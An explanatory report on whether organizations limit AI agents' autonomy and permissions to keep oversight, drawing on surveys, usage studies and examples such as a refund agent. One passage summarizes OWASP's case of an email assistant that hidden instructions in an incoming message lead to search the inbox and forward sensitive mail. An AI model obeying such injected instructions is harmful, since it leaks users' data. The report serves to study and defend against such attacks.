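# Do organizations give up AI agent capability to keep oversight?

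## What firms limit when they deploy an AI agent, and why

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. A retailer might give one access to its order records and payment system to settle complaints, and a software company might give one access to a code repository to fix a bug. Firms usually limit the agents they deploy. They restrict what the agent can open or change, stop it after a set number of steps, or require a person's approval before it spends money or deletes anything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed nearly a million actions by agents running on the AI company's models, and found that 80% of those actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one such safeguard. The figure is rough because Anthropic's own model classified the actions, often without information about the customer's wider system.

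When a firm limits an AI agent, it may be giving up some of what the agent could do so that its staff can follow the work and step in. It is an open question whether firms really make this trade, what they lose by it and whether it will last. People disagree partly because they use one word for several things.

### Capability, autonomy and permission

No definition of an AI agent is generally accepted, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its guidance for companies, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) offer a workable test in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They look for a loop in which the system plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. A program that looks up an order, finds the delivery date missing, tries the courier's tracking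 page instead and then writes to the customer has such a loop, while one that sends each incoming email through a language model once and files the answer does not. Software around the model, called the "harness", turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, so a firm can put a checkpoint there without altering the model.

An agent's capability, autonomy and permission are separate properties. Capability is what the agent could do without external limits. Autonomy is how much it decides and does before a person steps in. Permission is what the firm authorizes it to read, change or trigger, regardless of what it can technically do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action,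 while an agent that runs all day in the background unsupervised has high autonomy even if its only tool is a calculator. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which makes the two harder to distinguish.

The distinction matters in practice because a firm can solve the same problem by limiting different things. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, describes an assistant that summarizes a person's email. An attacker sends a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive material and forwards it. The developer could have blocked the theft by using a mail tool with no sending function, logging the assistant in with read-only rights, or making the user press "send" on every draft. The first two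 remove the assistant's ability to send mail, while the third keeps it but takes up a person's time. Practitioners have grown more worried about this kind of fault, which rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 ranking of threats from language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy they exercise in practice. This gap does not necessarily reduce the amount of work that gets done. If a clerk approves an agent's step in two seconds and the job then proceeds as it would have anyway, the firm loses almost no work even though the overhang exists.

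### Legibility

A firm that gives up some of an agent's capability hopes to gain what the political scientist James C. Scott called legibility. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a book about governments, Scott argued that an administrator who has to govern something from a distance first simplifies it until it is readable from there, and that the simplification destroys things the administrator had not thought to count. He retold the main cases in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound. In one, people in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names work for residents, but an ambulance dispatcher cannot use either because several nearby towns have their own Durham Road, so the state calls it Route 77.

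The forests of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony are the more harmful case. Officials who wanted predictable revenue counted only the saleable timber, leaving out the fodder, thatch, medicines and firewood that local people took from the forest. Foresters then replanted to suit the accounts, with a single species, all of one age, in straight rows. For nearly a century the new forests gave steady yields at low cost. Once they had used up the soil that the old forest had built, growth fell steeply, and storms and disease did more damage than before.

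An AI agent's work is legible to the extent that people in the firm can see, follow and reconstruct what the agent did and why. A firm can make the work more legible by recording what the agent does or, more drastically, by breaking the work into uniform steps that a reviewer can check quickly. The second approach would probably reduce what the agent can do, most likely by leaving it unable to handle unusual cases that fit none of the steps.

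Legibility differs from three neighbouring ideas:

- Reliability is how consistently the agent succeeds over repeated attempts. An agent can be right 99 times in 100 while nobody is able to say how it reached any of its answers.
- Control is the power to stop the agent or change its course. A firm with an off switch and no records has control without legibility.
- Oversight is legibility together with the power and the attention to correct or stop the agent. A perfect log that nobody opens gives a firm legibility and no oversight.

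A standard reply to Scott's argument also applies to AI agents. The economist Brad DeLong, in Cato Unbound's *perhaps sometimes* (2010), pointed out that a state that cannot see society also cannot protect people from bandits and local bosses. A firm that cannot see what its agent does likewise cannot protect its customers from it. But the analogy has limits. A manager can often loosen an agent's settings in an afternoon, while the forests that Scott's foresters destroyed took generations to grow. Villagers also knew things about their woods that no official did, and it is doubtful that an agent's unconstrained way of working holds comparable knowledge, though this probably varies by task. Scott extended his argument to large companies, but added that for capitalists "simplification must pay". If he is right, firms will keep an agent legible for as long as doing so is profitable.

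### The limits a firm can set

Most of the limits in use are ordinary measures from software engineering and office procedure.

| Limit | What it does | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | Staff write the sequence of steps in advance and the agent works through them | Autonomy |
| Step limit | Software halts the agent after a set number of actions or rounds of the loop | Autonomy |
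| Tool list | The agent can call the tools on the list and no others | Permission |
| Read-only access | The agent can look things up but cannot alter them | Permission |
| Scoped credentials | The agent's login opens only the records and functions that one task needs | Permission |
| Sandbox | The agent acts freely in an isolated environment and can reach little outside it | Permission |
| Approval gate | The agent waits at a chosen point until a person, or another system, allows the action | Autonomy |
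| Logging | The system records what the agent did, for staff to read later | Legibility |

Tool lists, read-only access and scoped credentials all apply an old security rule, least privilege, under which a program or user gets only the access its task needs. Logging differs because it takes nothing away from the agent, so OWASP lists it among measures that will not prevent harmful actions but can reduce the damage. IMDA advises firms to build limits into the system wherever they can. Access rules that block a tool are stronger than a prompt instruction asking the agent not to use it.

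Firms limit their agents for several reasons, and only some of these involve trading capability for oversight. Agents make mistakes, outsiders can manipulate them, as in the mailbox case, and somebody in the firm must answer for the result. A company that halts its agent after four steps because the fifth usually goes wrong gives up very little, since the agent could not reliably do more. The company does make the trade if the agent would have finished correctly and was halted so that a manager could follow what happened. The limit looks the same from outside in both cases, so it is hard to infer motives from a count of how many firms use it.

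### A scale that separates "can" from "may"

Several published scales rank agents by autonomy. Feng and colleagues grade them by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The scale most relevant to whether firms trade capability for oversight is in *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), whose authors all work at the oil company ExxonMobil. It gives each system one grade for what it is technically capable of and another for what the company lets it do.

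| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognizes patterns and returns results when called | "Hands on": a person invokes the agent for each bounded task |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | "Instructions on": the agent recommends and people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that a person has defined | "Eyes on": the agent acts under supervision, with approval, reversibility or other mitigation |
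| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | "Mind on": people set goals and constraints and do not approve single steps |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation, monitoring and adapting as it goes | "Mind off": people set policy and the agent decides within it |

Reviewers first grade the system's capability, which sets a ceiling on its autonomy. Then they decide whether the risk at a given level of autonomy is acceptable, considering the possible harm, whether anyone could reverse it and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the lowest level considered, the system goes back for redesign. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to fall between A1 and A3.

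Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that ExxonMobil runs one level below their capability. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It rates C4 for capability but runs at A3, because an unchecked repair can corrupt systems downstream. They call this limit "a deliberate governance choice". The second helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It rates C3 but only advises, at A2, because there is no independent record to check its answers against, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well.

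This evidence covers only two systems, described by the people who run them, and includes no measurement of what was lost by using the lower setting. Reliability is also a reason for limits. Each component of the first system reasons for only three or four steps at a time because, according to Zheng and colleagues, language models become unreliable over longer chains. They also say that the company could move the first system between A2 and A3 as its means of reversing errors improve, and that parts of the second may advance to A3 once automatic checks mature.

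The scale also has a flaw. Its allowed levels widen the agent's scope and loosen supervision together, so a single number represents both permission and autonomy. The calculator agent that runs unsupervised all day has no obvious place on it. IMDA avoids this problem by treating the range of actions open to an agent and its freedom to decide as separate axes.

### A refund agent, set up in three ways

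Refunds are a common example in the AI industry. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes a "Refund agent" and advises developers to have the agent pass large refunds to a person, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*. Suppose a retailer receives 1,000 refund requests a week, 900 of them for $100 or less, and a clerk needs three minutes to check each one. The same agent handles every request by reading it, looking up the order and applying the refund policy.

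In the first set-up, the agent only drafts a recommendation and a reply to the customer, and it has no access to the payment system. The firm can see every case before any money moves and can stop every payment. A clerk must still do all the checking and paying, which takes about 50 hours a week, and a customer who writes on Friday night may wait until Monday. Oversight also depends on the clerk's attention. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has usually been right, and a clerk reading the eight-hundredth sound recommendation of the week is clearly at risk of it.

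In the second arrangement, the agent pays refunds of up to $100 itself and asks for approval above that. The clerk's load falls to 100 cases, or five hours. The firm sees large claims before they are paid and small ones only in the log. It can stop any single large loss, but as much as $90,000 a week could go out in small payments that nobody reviewed beforehand, unless the firm also caps the weekly total. Customers who discover the $100 threshold can also be expected to submit claims for $99, a problem Scott would recognize. When France taxed houses by their doors and windows, peasants began building houses with as few of either as possible. The agent also doesn't settle the 100 large claims, some of which it would have settled correctly on its own.

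In the third arrangement, the agent pays whatever it judges to be due, and an auditor spends two and a half hours a week reading 50 cases picked at random. No refund waits for approval. The log covers every case, but staff read only one entry in twenty. The firm can stop future payments by withdrawing the agent's access, but recovering money already paid to a customer is slow and unpleasant. Suppose the agent has misread one clause of the policy and gets ten refunds a week wrong. The chance that a week's sample includes at least one of them is about 40%, so on average the error runs for two and a half weeks before one of these refunds reaches the auditor, and longer if the auditor fails to spot the mistake.

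On ExxonMobil's scale, the agent that drafts is at A2 and the one that pays freely is at A4. The capped agent is at A3 or A4, depending on the size of the claim, and real deployments are often mixed in the same way. Dayos, a Singapore automation company whose case IMDA reports, sorts its internal IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and these are audited every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and waits for an engineer's approval. It does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes. Dayos says it keeps the agent away from these requests because the technology is not yet mature enough, and that it will reconsider as safeguards improve. Dayos sells the platform, so it has reason to present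 it well.

### Three views of the exchange

One view is that firms knowingly accept less completed work from an agent so that they can follow what it does and stop it, and that they will keep doing so as models improve. A second is that the limits are temporary, and that firms will loosen them as staff come to trust the agent and competitors with fewer limits pull ahead. A third is that firms don't have to give up capability for oversight, because good controls let them safely hand over more work.

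All three views are consistent with ExxonMobil's and Dayos's current settings. They disagree about whether a limit still reduces finished work once the errors it prevents are counted, and about whether the people responsible for approvals and logs actually review them. If the first view is right, limits on consequential work should hold even as agents become more reliable. If the second is right, those limits should loosen over time whether or not anything replaces them. If the third is right, they should loosen where better controls become available. Law, liability and insurance make these predictions harder to test because they can keep a limit in place after the firm would have dropped it.

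## The view that firms choose control and will keep choosing it

Supporters of this view expect firms to keep limiting their agents as models improve, because they think the limits come from how companies work rather than from what the models can do. There is good evidence that firms set limits on purpose. The evidence on what firms hope to gain from them is more mixed, and there is little yet on how long the limits will last.

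### What the builders of deployed agents report

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed evidence. The researchers interviewed 20 teams that had built agents for real users, from April to November 2025. They also ran an online survey from July to October, which drew 306 responses. Their main survey figures come from the 86 respondents who said their agent was in production or in a pilot.

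Of the 60 people who answered a question about step counts, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before it needs a person's input, and 47% said fewer than five. Among the interviewed teams, 16 of 20 had written the sequence of work in advance. One team's insurance agent always looks up the customer's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to carry out each part, but the parts and their order are fixed. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox where automated tests check the agent's work.

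Other teams limited their agents' access, including six that made it read-only. One of these read-only agents diagnoses faults in running computer systems and writes a report with a proposed fix. Engineers then decide whether to apply the fix.

People also do much of the checking. Of 31 respondents, 74% rely on people to judge whether the agent's output is good enough, and 52% use a second language model to do so. Every interviewed team that uses a model this way also keeps human reviewers. The model scores each answer, an expert reviews the doubtful ones, and people read a sample, such as 5%, of the answers that passed.

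Pan and colleagues conclude that practitioners "deliberately trade-off additional agent capability for production reliability", and write elsewhere that teams "balance capability with controllability". They are more cautious about the future, suggesting that human involvement "has a potential to endure as a deliberate design principle". Reliability and controllability are different goals, though, and much of the dispute over this view is about which one firms give up capability to get.

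Two of the findings strongly suggest that the limits are deliberate. When Pan and colleagues added prototypes and research systems to the sample, the agents ran for more steps before a person stepped in, and some had no explicit limit. Developers can evidently build agents that run for longer, but they limit them in production. The interviewed teams also mostly chose the most capable and expensive models on sale, because the price was small next to the cost of doing the work by hand. So these firms pay for the most capable models but limit their autonomy and permissions. They may be leaving some of that capability unused, or they may be using a stronger model to make each short step more dependable.

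The study also gives a commercial reason for limits to last. Faster work was the most common motive for using an agent, chosen by 73% of the 66 people who answered, yet two thirds of respondents allow the agent minutes or longer to respond. Interviewees explained that even a slow agent is faster than the people it helps or replaces. For example, if an agent with an approval gate turns a two-day job into a one-hour job, removing the gate might save another half hour. Most of the time is saved with the gate in place, so a manager who is nervous about removing it loses little by waiting.

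### How far the 2025 figures can be trusted

Pan and colleagues recruited through a Berkeley summit on agents, a practitioners' meetup, a research retreat, social media and their own professional networks, so the sample leans towards developers in those circles. They acknowledge that a study of working deployments favours successful ones. It would miss firms that let their agents act freely and soon shut them down, as well as firms that did the same successfully but kept quiet about it. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either side of the 68%. Some of the researchers work at IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and the funders include Amazon, Google and Accenture.

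A bigger problem is that the step count doesn't distinguish agents that finish a task from agents that are stopped. Respondents reported how many steps their agent can take "until user input is required", so an agent that answers a question in four steps and waits for the next one is grouped with one that software halts after four. A follow-up question listed three explanations for the number: the complexity of the problem, unpredictability in the agent's planning, and preset limits. Only the last is clearly a limit that somebody set. Teams did describe intentional step limits in interviews, but the 68% is best read as an upper bound on how many firms stop their agents early. The 74% similarly combines people who test an agent during development with people who check its work in daily use, so it does not mean that three quarters of these agents wait for approval.

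The figures are also old for this field. The models in use included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, all released by August 2025. A revised version of *Measuring Agents in Production* appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, but it uses the same fieldwork and gives the same 68%, so it cannot show whether these teams have since raised their limits.

### Different settings inside one firm

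More recent interviews give a better view of how firms decide. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 about how their organizations use generative AI in software work. They found that an AI system's authority often varies with the stage of the work, even within one company.

At a firm that modernizes old business software, autonomous agents work out what the old code does and carry out much of the conversion, while people keep firm control of high-stakes decisions about the system's overall structure. The interviewee there said, "I don't trust AI at all", and relied on quality gates and human validation instead. An educational technology company lets language models write code and review each other's code, but it also leaves decisions about overall structure to people. In a team that builds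 driver-assistance systems for cars, AI has little influence on the design of the whole system, somewhat more on the construction of components, and a growing role in tidying up individual modules.

The authority firms give AI agents differs from stage to stage, even though the staff and the company are the same and the models often will be too. Somebody has decided that it should differ, which counts against the view that firms simply hand over as much as the technology can take. But these decisions also follow how easy a mistake is to catch. A program that doesn't compile fails in seconds, while a poor choice of architecture may take years to become apparent. A firm that cared only about getting correct results would therefore set much the same limits.

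The clearest case in these interviews of a firm knowingly giving up some of AI's value to keep control is a retail bank. Its policy requires a person in the loop for every AI system, and its AI makes suggestions without acting on its own. The bank's engineering lead acknowledged that this limits the value the bank gets, and described it as a deliberate trade for lower risk in a regulated business. Bosch and colleagues treat the bank as a partial example of "unnecessary friction", meaning more safeguards than the AI's modest authority calls for. Whether the friction is unnecessary depends on what the bank would lose from a serious error, and the interview includes no estimate of that loss.

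The same interviews show practitioners restricting their systems on purpose, but they are evidence against the claim that firms will keep doing so. Nearly everyone described human review before action as the current default, but many expected to move towards monitoring, with people stepping in only when something looks wrong. An engineering consultant who works on underwater vehicles for energy companies wants people in the loop "at the start", and then to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grows. The consultant holds this view despite having seen a $5 million vehicle go off course during a controlled test, after engineers extended its autonomy without repeating the earlier trials. An architect of defence surveillance systems said that national law, not technical capability, kept a person responsible for lethal decisions, and expected the law to change rapidly in a war.

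### What executives say they want

Executives describe much the same situation as the builders, at least for now. Infosys, an Indian IT services company, and the advisory firm HFS Research (2026) surveyed more than 500 decision makers from the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents perform simple, rules-based tasks, and 16% reported enterprise-wide deployment, according to Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026). Only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data, and the report's summary is that enterprises "are choosing reliability over reach".

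However, the survey answers do not establish that firms chose control. A company whose best agent sorts invoices by rule may have decided to limit it to that, or may have tried something harder and failed. The report also attributes firms' caution to missing governance, poor access to data and unclear accountability, which sound more like things firms have not yet built than a preference for control. Its title, *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control*, shows that HFS and Infosys regard the present limits as something to fix. Infosys recommends its own AI product for this purpose in its announcement of the results.

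TCS (2026), another Indian IT services company, reported a 25-country survey of executives in November. Only 10% of the enterprises let agents carry out decisions without human approval across several functions. The executives also ranked security, risk and governance as the main influence on how and where they develop and deploy AI, ahead of cost and speed. This ranking is the best survey support for the idea that firms want control for reasons beyond accuracy. But it combines three concerns into one answer, so it doesn't separate companies that fear data theft from those that want their managers to understand each decision. TCS also sells the kind of governed AI systems that it recommends in its findings.

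### Slow organizations

Firms may want control today, but showing that they will still want it when models improve requires a further argument. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give one in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products that companies build with those methods, and the adoption of those products, which can go no faster than people and organizations change their habits. Their main historical comparison is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged the factory floor around many small motors and changed how they organized the work.

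Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that as machines take over more tasks, people will spend more of their working time controlling AI, which includes specifying tasks, monitoring and correcting. On this account, approving an AI agent's actions is an early form of what will become a normal job.

They restated the position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026. By then they called AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still argued that the pace of its effects would depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They also described a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with verifiable results and how well it performs on open-ended ones. If they are right about this, limits should last longest on open-ended work, where a firm can't quickly confirm that the agent was right.

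A survey by the services company Genpact fits the general pattern. Mills (2026), in *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment*, reported for Newsweek that 79% of the 2,005 executives surveyed had agents in production. On average, though, only 49% of the AI initiatives their companies had funded in the previous two years had delivered the value they expected. The obstacle they named most often, at 46%, was putting the time saved to use. A better model would not solve that problem, because it requires reorganizing people's work. These are executives' own assessments, and Genpact was sponsoring a Newsweek webinar on the same theme.

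But a company may still have its old approvals because it has not got round to redesigning them, which is different from choosing to keep them. Factories were eventually rebuilt for electricity, so the comparison with electrification supports the view that limits on agents will outlast the weaknesses of today's models by some years, but it gives little evidence about whether they will remain in twenty years. Only the prediction about control work implies that the limits will last, and it has little data behind it so far.

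In another report, HFS Research (2026) found that 545 executives from very large firms expected to scale their use of agents in 17 months on average. Companies are often too optimistic about their own timetables, but the finding still counts against the idea that most of them have chosen their current limits for good. HFS recommends replacing layers of manual approval with permissions, escalation and record-keeping built into operations, which would let firms keep oversight without many of the manual approvals.

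### Does a step limit give anything up?

The main objection to this view is that firms may have no capability to give up. A limit takes little away if the agent would usually have failed without it, as with the short chains of reasoning in ExxonMobil's drilling-data system.

In the arithmetic behind the objection, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one failed step spoils the job. The chance of completing *n* steps correctly is therefore *pⁿ*.

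| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Under 1% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will, on its own, correctly finish only about 37 of 100 jobs that take a hundred steps each. If it stops every ten steps and a reviewer finds and repairs every mistake, all 100 jobs come out right. That takes 1,000 reviews, or about 16 for each of the 63 extra correct jobs. In this case, limiting the agent increases the amount of work finished correctly, so it makes little sense to call the limit a sacrifice.

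If the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it finishes about 90 jobs correctly on its own, so the same 1,000 reviews rescue only ten jobs, at roughly 100 reviews each. That might still be worthwhile for a drilling company, because one wrong decision can ruin a well, but it almost certainly isn't for a retailer handling small refunds. A retailer that kept all the stops would be giving up a good deal of low-cost, correct work, and only then would there be a choice of control over capability for the first view to explain.

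These assumptions are crude. Agents catch some of their own mistakes and try again, which raises the odds of success on long jobs, and some steps are harder than others. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) analyzes a large company's purchasing records, from order to payment, and argues for studying the whole path through a process rather than each step in isolation. Most situations in those records looked familiar, but past cases gave too little guidance on some decisions about what to do next. A firm that found such decisions in its own process could require approval there and let the agent run through the rest. A uniform limit of ten steps would then restrict the agent more than necessary, even if the agent were unreliable.

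The builders' stated priorities favour the objection. Pan and colleagues asked respondents to rank five groups of concerns by importance for development and deployment. The group containing robustness, reliability and scalability came first for 38%, and the group containing privacy, user trust and regulatory compliance came first for 17%. Only 3% put "Transparency and Governance" first, the group closest to legibility, which covers explainability, fairness and accountability. This evidence suggests that firms are seeking reliability and getting legibility along with it.

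That 3% is probably one person, since the exact shares (37.9%, 17.2% and 3.4%) match eleven, five and one out of 29 people. The respondents were also mostly engineers, whose job is to make the agent work, and they were asked about their priorities in general, not about why they had set a limit. The executives in the TCS survey, who answer for the consequences, put governance near the top. The results may differ partly because the respondents had different jobs, and partly because TCS counted security together with governance and Pan and colleagues did not.

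In a sense, firms also want both capability and oversight. A development lead at an aviation software company told Bosch and colleagues about output that is right eight times out of ten, with no dependable way to tell which two are wrong. A firm in that position has to check all ten. It badly needs to be able to follow the agent's work, but only because the agent makes mistakes that nothing else will catch. Better agents or better automatic checks would reduce that need. So a firm can sincerely value being able to see the work and still stop looking once the work is good enough. This kind of demand seems to me unlikely to make firms keep giving up capability for oversight.

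### Data that would separate the motives

The most useful evidence would come from firms that change models and keep records of their step limits. If the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, an agent can take about 105 steps with the same 90% chance of success it used to have over ten. A firm that wants only reliability should therefore raise its step limit about tenfold once it has confirmed the improvement. If it leaves the limit at ten, it may value the stops for legibility or for protection from legal liability, or nobody may have looked at the setting. Researchers would need to ask why the limit stayed the same. If there was no good reason, the result is what Anthropic calls deployment overhang.

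Firms could also measure how much capability a limit gives up. When the agent reaches its tenth step on a real job, a copy could continue in a sandbox while the original waits for a person. Comparing the two afterwards would show how many jobs the agent would have finished correctly on its own. If almost none of the copies succeed, the limit gives up little. If most succeed and the firm still keeps the limit after seeing the result, it is knowingly trading capability for oversight.

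A third comparison would be between jobs with quick automatic checks and jobs without them. Code can be compiled and tested, while the insurance team in the interviews sometimes learns of a mistake only from a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient. A firm that cares about correct results would give its agent plenty of room where tests can confirm the outcome, even if nobody can follow how the agent got there, whereas a firm that cares about following the work would restrict the agent in both kinds of job. The only team among the 20 to allow open exploration did so where automated tests could verify the result, which fits the reliability motive, but this is a single case.

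Managers could also face the choice directly. Suppose two agents have the same price and legal position. One gets 99% of cases right but leaves no usable record, while the other gets 95% right and leaves a full record. A manager who chooses the second gives up four correct cases in every hundred to be able to see how the work was done.

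## The view that limits give way to trust and competition

Supporters of this view think firms limit their agents mainly because agents are new, and that trust and competition will loosen the limits. Oversight can decrease through many small changes to settings, each of which seems sensible at the time, without any manager deciding that oversight is no longer worth having.

The evidence on trust comes mostly from programmers, who can often loosen an agent's limits themselves with a keystroke. The claim that limits give way to competition rests more on argument than on data.

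### What users do as they gain experience

The study in which Anthropic found safeguards on 80% of agent actions also measured how long agents work alone. The 80% figure comes from a sample of actions taken through the company's API, which other firms' software uses to call its models. The sample covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could see each action only in isolation. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, they could follow whole sessions, and they timed each turn from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

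The median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout the months of the study, with little change, but a small number of ambitious jobs ran for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled from under 25 minutes to over 45.

Experienced users were also less likely to approve actions by hand. By default, Claude Code required approval for each action, but users could switch to full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as a sign of growing trust.

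Part of the rise may reflect which users reach high session counts. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted a freer agent from the start, and people disappointed with the agent probably left long before their 750th session. The curve could therefore slope upwards even if few individuals changed their habits.

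In the API sample, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This fits poorly with the view that firms choose control and will keep it, which predicts that limits will last longest on difficult, open-ended work. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users probably bring more of the complex tasks. Both percentages are upper bounds, because the model that labelled the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. However, a customer may review the finished compiler, and the record of a single action would not show that.

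### How large is the deployment overhang?

Anthropic concluded from these data that there is a significant deployment overhang, partly because the length of turns rose smoothly. If better models alone explained the longer turns, the length should have jumped with each release. The smooth rise could reflect growing trust and more ambitious tasks, but it could also reflect improvements to Claude Code itself, which Anthropic's engineers were making daily.

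Anthropic cites data from its own staff as further evidence of an overhang. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times a person stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures fit at least as well with employees stepping in less because the agent failed less, which would mean they were adjusting their supervision to its reliability.

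Anthropic also compared its longest turns with an estimate by METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic's 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the first number measures how long a person would need and the second how long Claude ran, and a fast model might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes. Few firms would also hand over a job with a 50% chance of failure.

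An overhang of some size is likely, but nobody has measured it. The companies that promote the idea also have a financial interest in it, because they earn more when customers let agents do more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* pointed out that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, make a similar argument.

### Watching instead of approving

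Users who approve fewer actions may still be supervising. Anthropic found that people with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Someone who approves each action rarely needs to interrupt, but someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic therefore argues that experienced users still supervise, but in a different way. It also advises regulators against requiring a person to approve every action, since this would add friction without necessarily improving safety.

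The interruptions are weaker evidence of oversight than they first appear. Anthropic found that users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. Even experienced users let about ten in eleven turns run without interrupting, and the interruption rate doesn't measure whether they were watching those turns.

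A later study gives better support to the idea that users keep some kinds of control and hand over others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Users who knew the subject well also delegated more at a time. An expert's prompt typically set off 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice's. These experts knew more about the task, which isn't the same as having used the agent for longer. Still, the result suggests that users who hand over more, and give up a close view of individual commands, aren't necessarily careless.

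Both studies cover one company's products, and Claude assigned most of the labels. The findings about turns and approvals come from programming, where people can test an agent's work before they release it. Claude Code also starts everyone on manual approval, so some of the later change may be people choosing the settings they always wanted.

The longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January 2026. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that people were also moving from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks. If so, the rise to 45 minutes partly reflects people experimenting in their own time and is a poor guide to what their employers would allow.

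### Later measurements

Researchers at Stanford have since measured some of the same behaviour independently in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn took about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes, so there were again many short turns and a few very long ones. In under 20% of sessions in February, an agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept. That share rose to over 50% in the most recent months.

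Users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate was stable over time. People may not have been replacing approval with close watching, since one might then expect interruptions to rise as agents wrote more of the code. But developers objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, including in sessions where it wrote nearly everything, so they were evidently reviewing its output. That kind of oversight suits code, which a developer can throw away before anyone runs it, but it would be little use to the retailer in the refund example, whose agent has already paid the customer.

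OpenAI's data on its rival coding agent, Codex, also show users handing over larger jobs. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used an automated classifier to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request from a sample of individual accounts. The share of users who sent at least one task estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026, and the share for tasks of eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. But these figures describe only the work people requested, and a user can hand over a day's work and still approve every command.

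Running times are closer to a measure of autonomy, and they grew mainly among the heaviest users. In June 2026 the median OpenAI employee had agents working for 2.5 hours a day. The employee at the 99th percentile had them working for about 71 hours a day, which requires running several at once. That figure had grown by 88% since early April. Outside OpenAI, the 99th percentile grew by about 50% for individual accounts and 25% for organizational ones, while the median user still ran the agent only occasionally. The slower growth in organizations is consistent with firms restricting their agents, but Johnston and colleagues did not record what limits the firms had set.

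Claude Code's approval prompt is the clearest case of a limit weakening. People who face hundreds of prompts get tired of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed some commands without a prompt, often one broad enough to allow nearly anything, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

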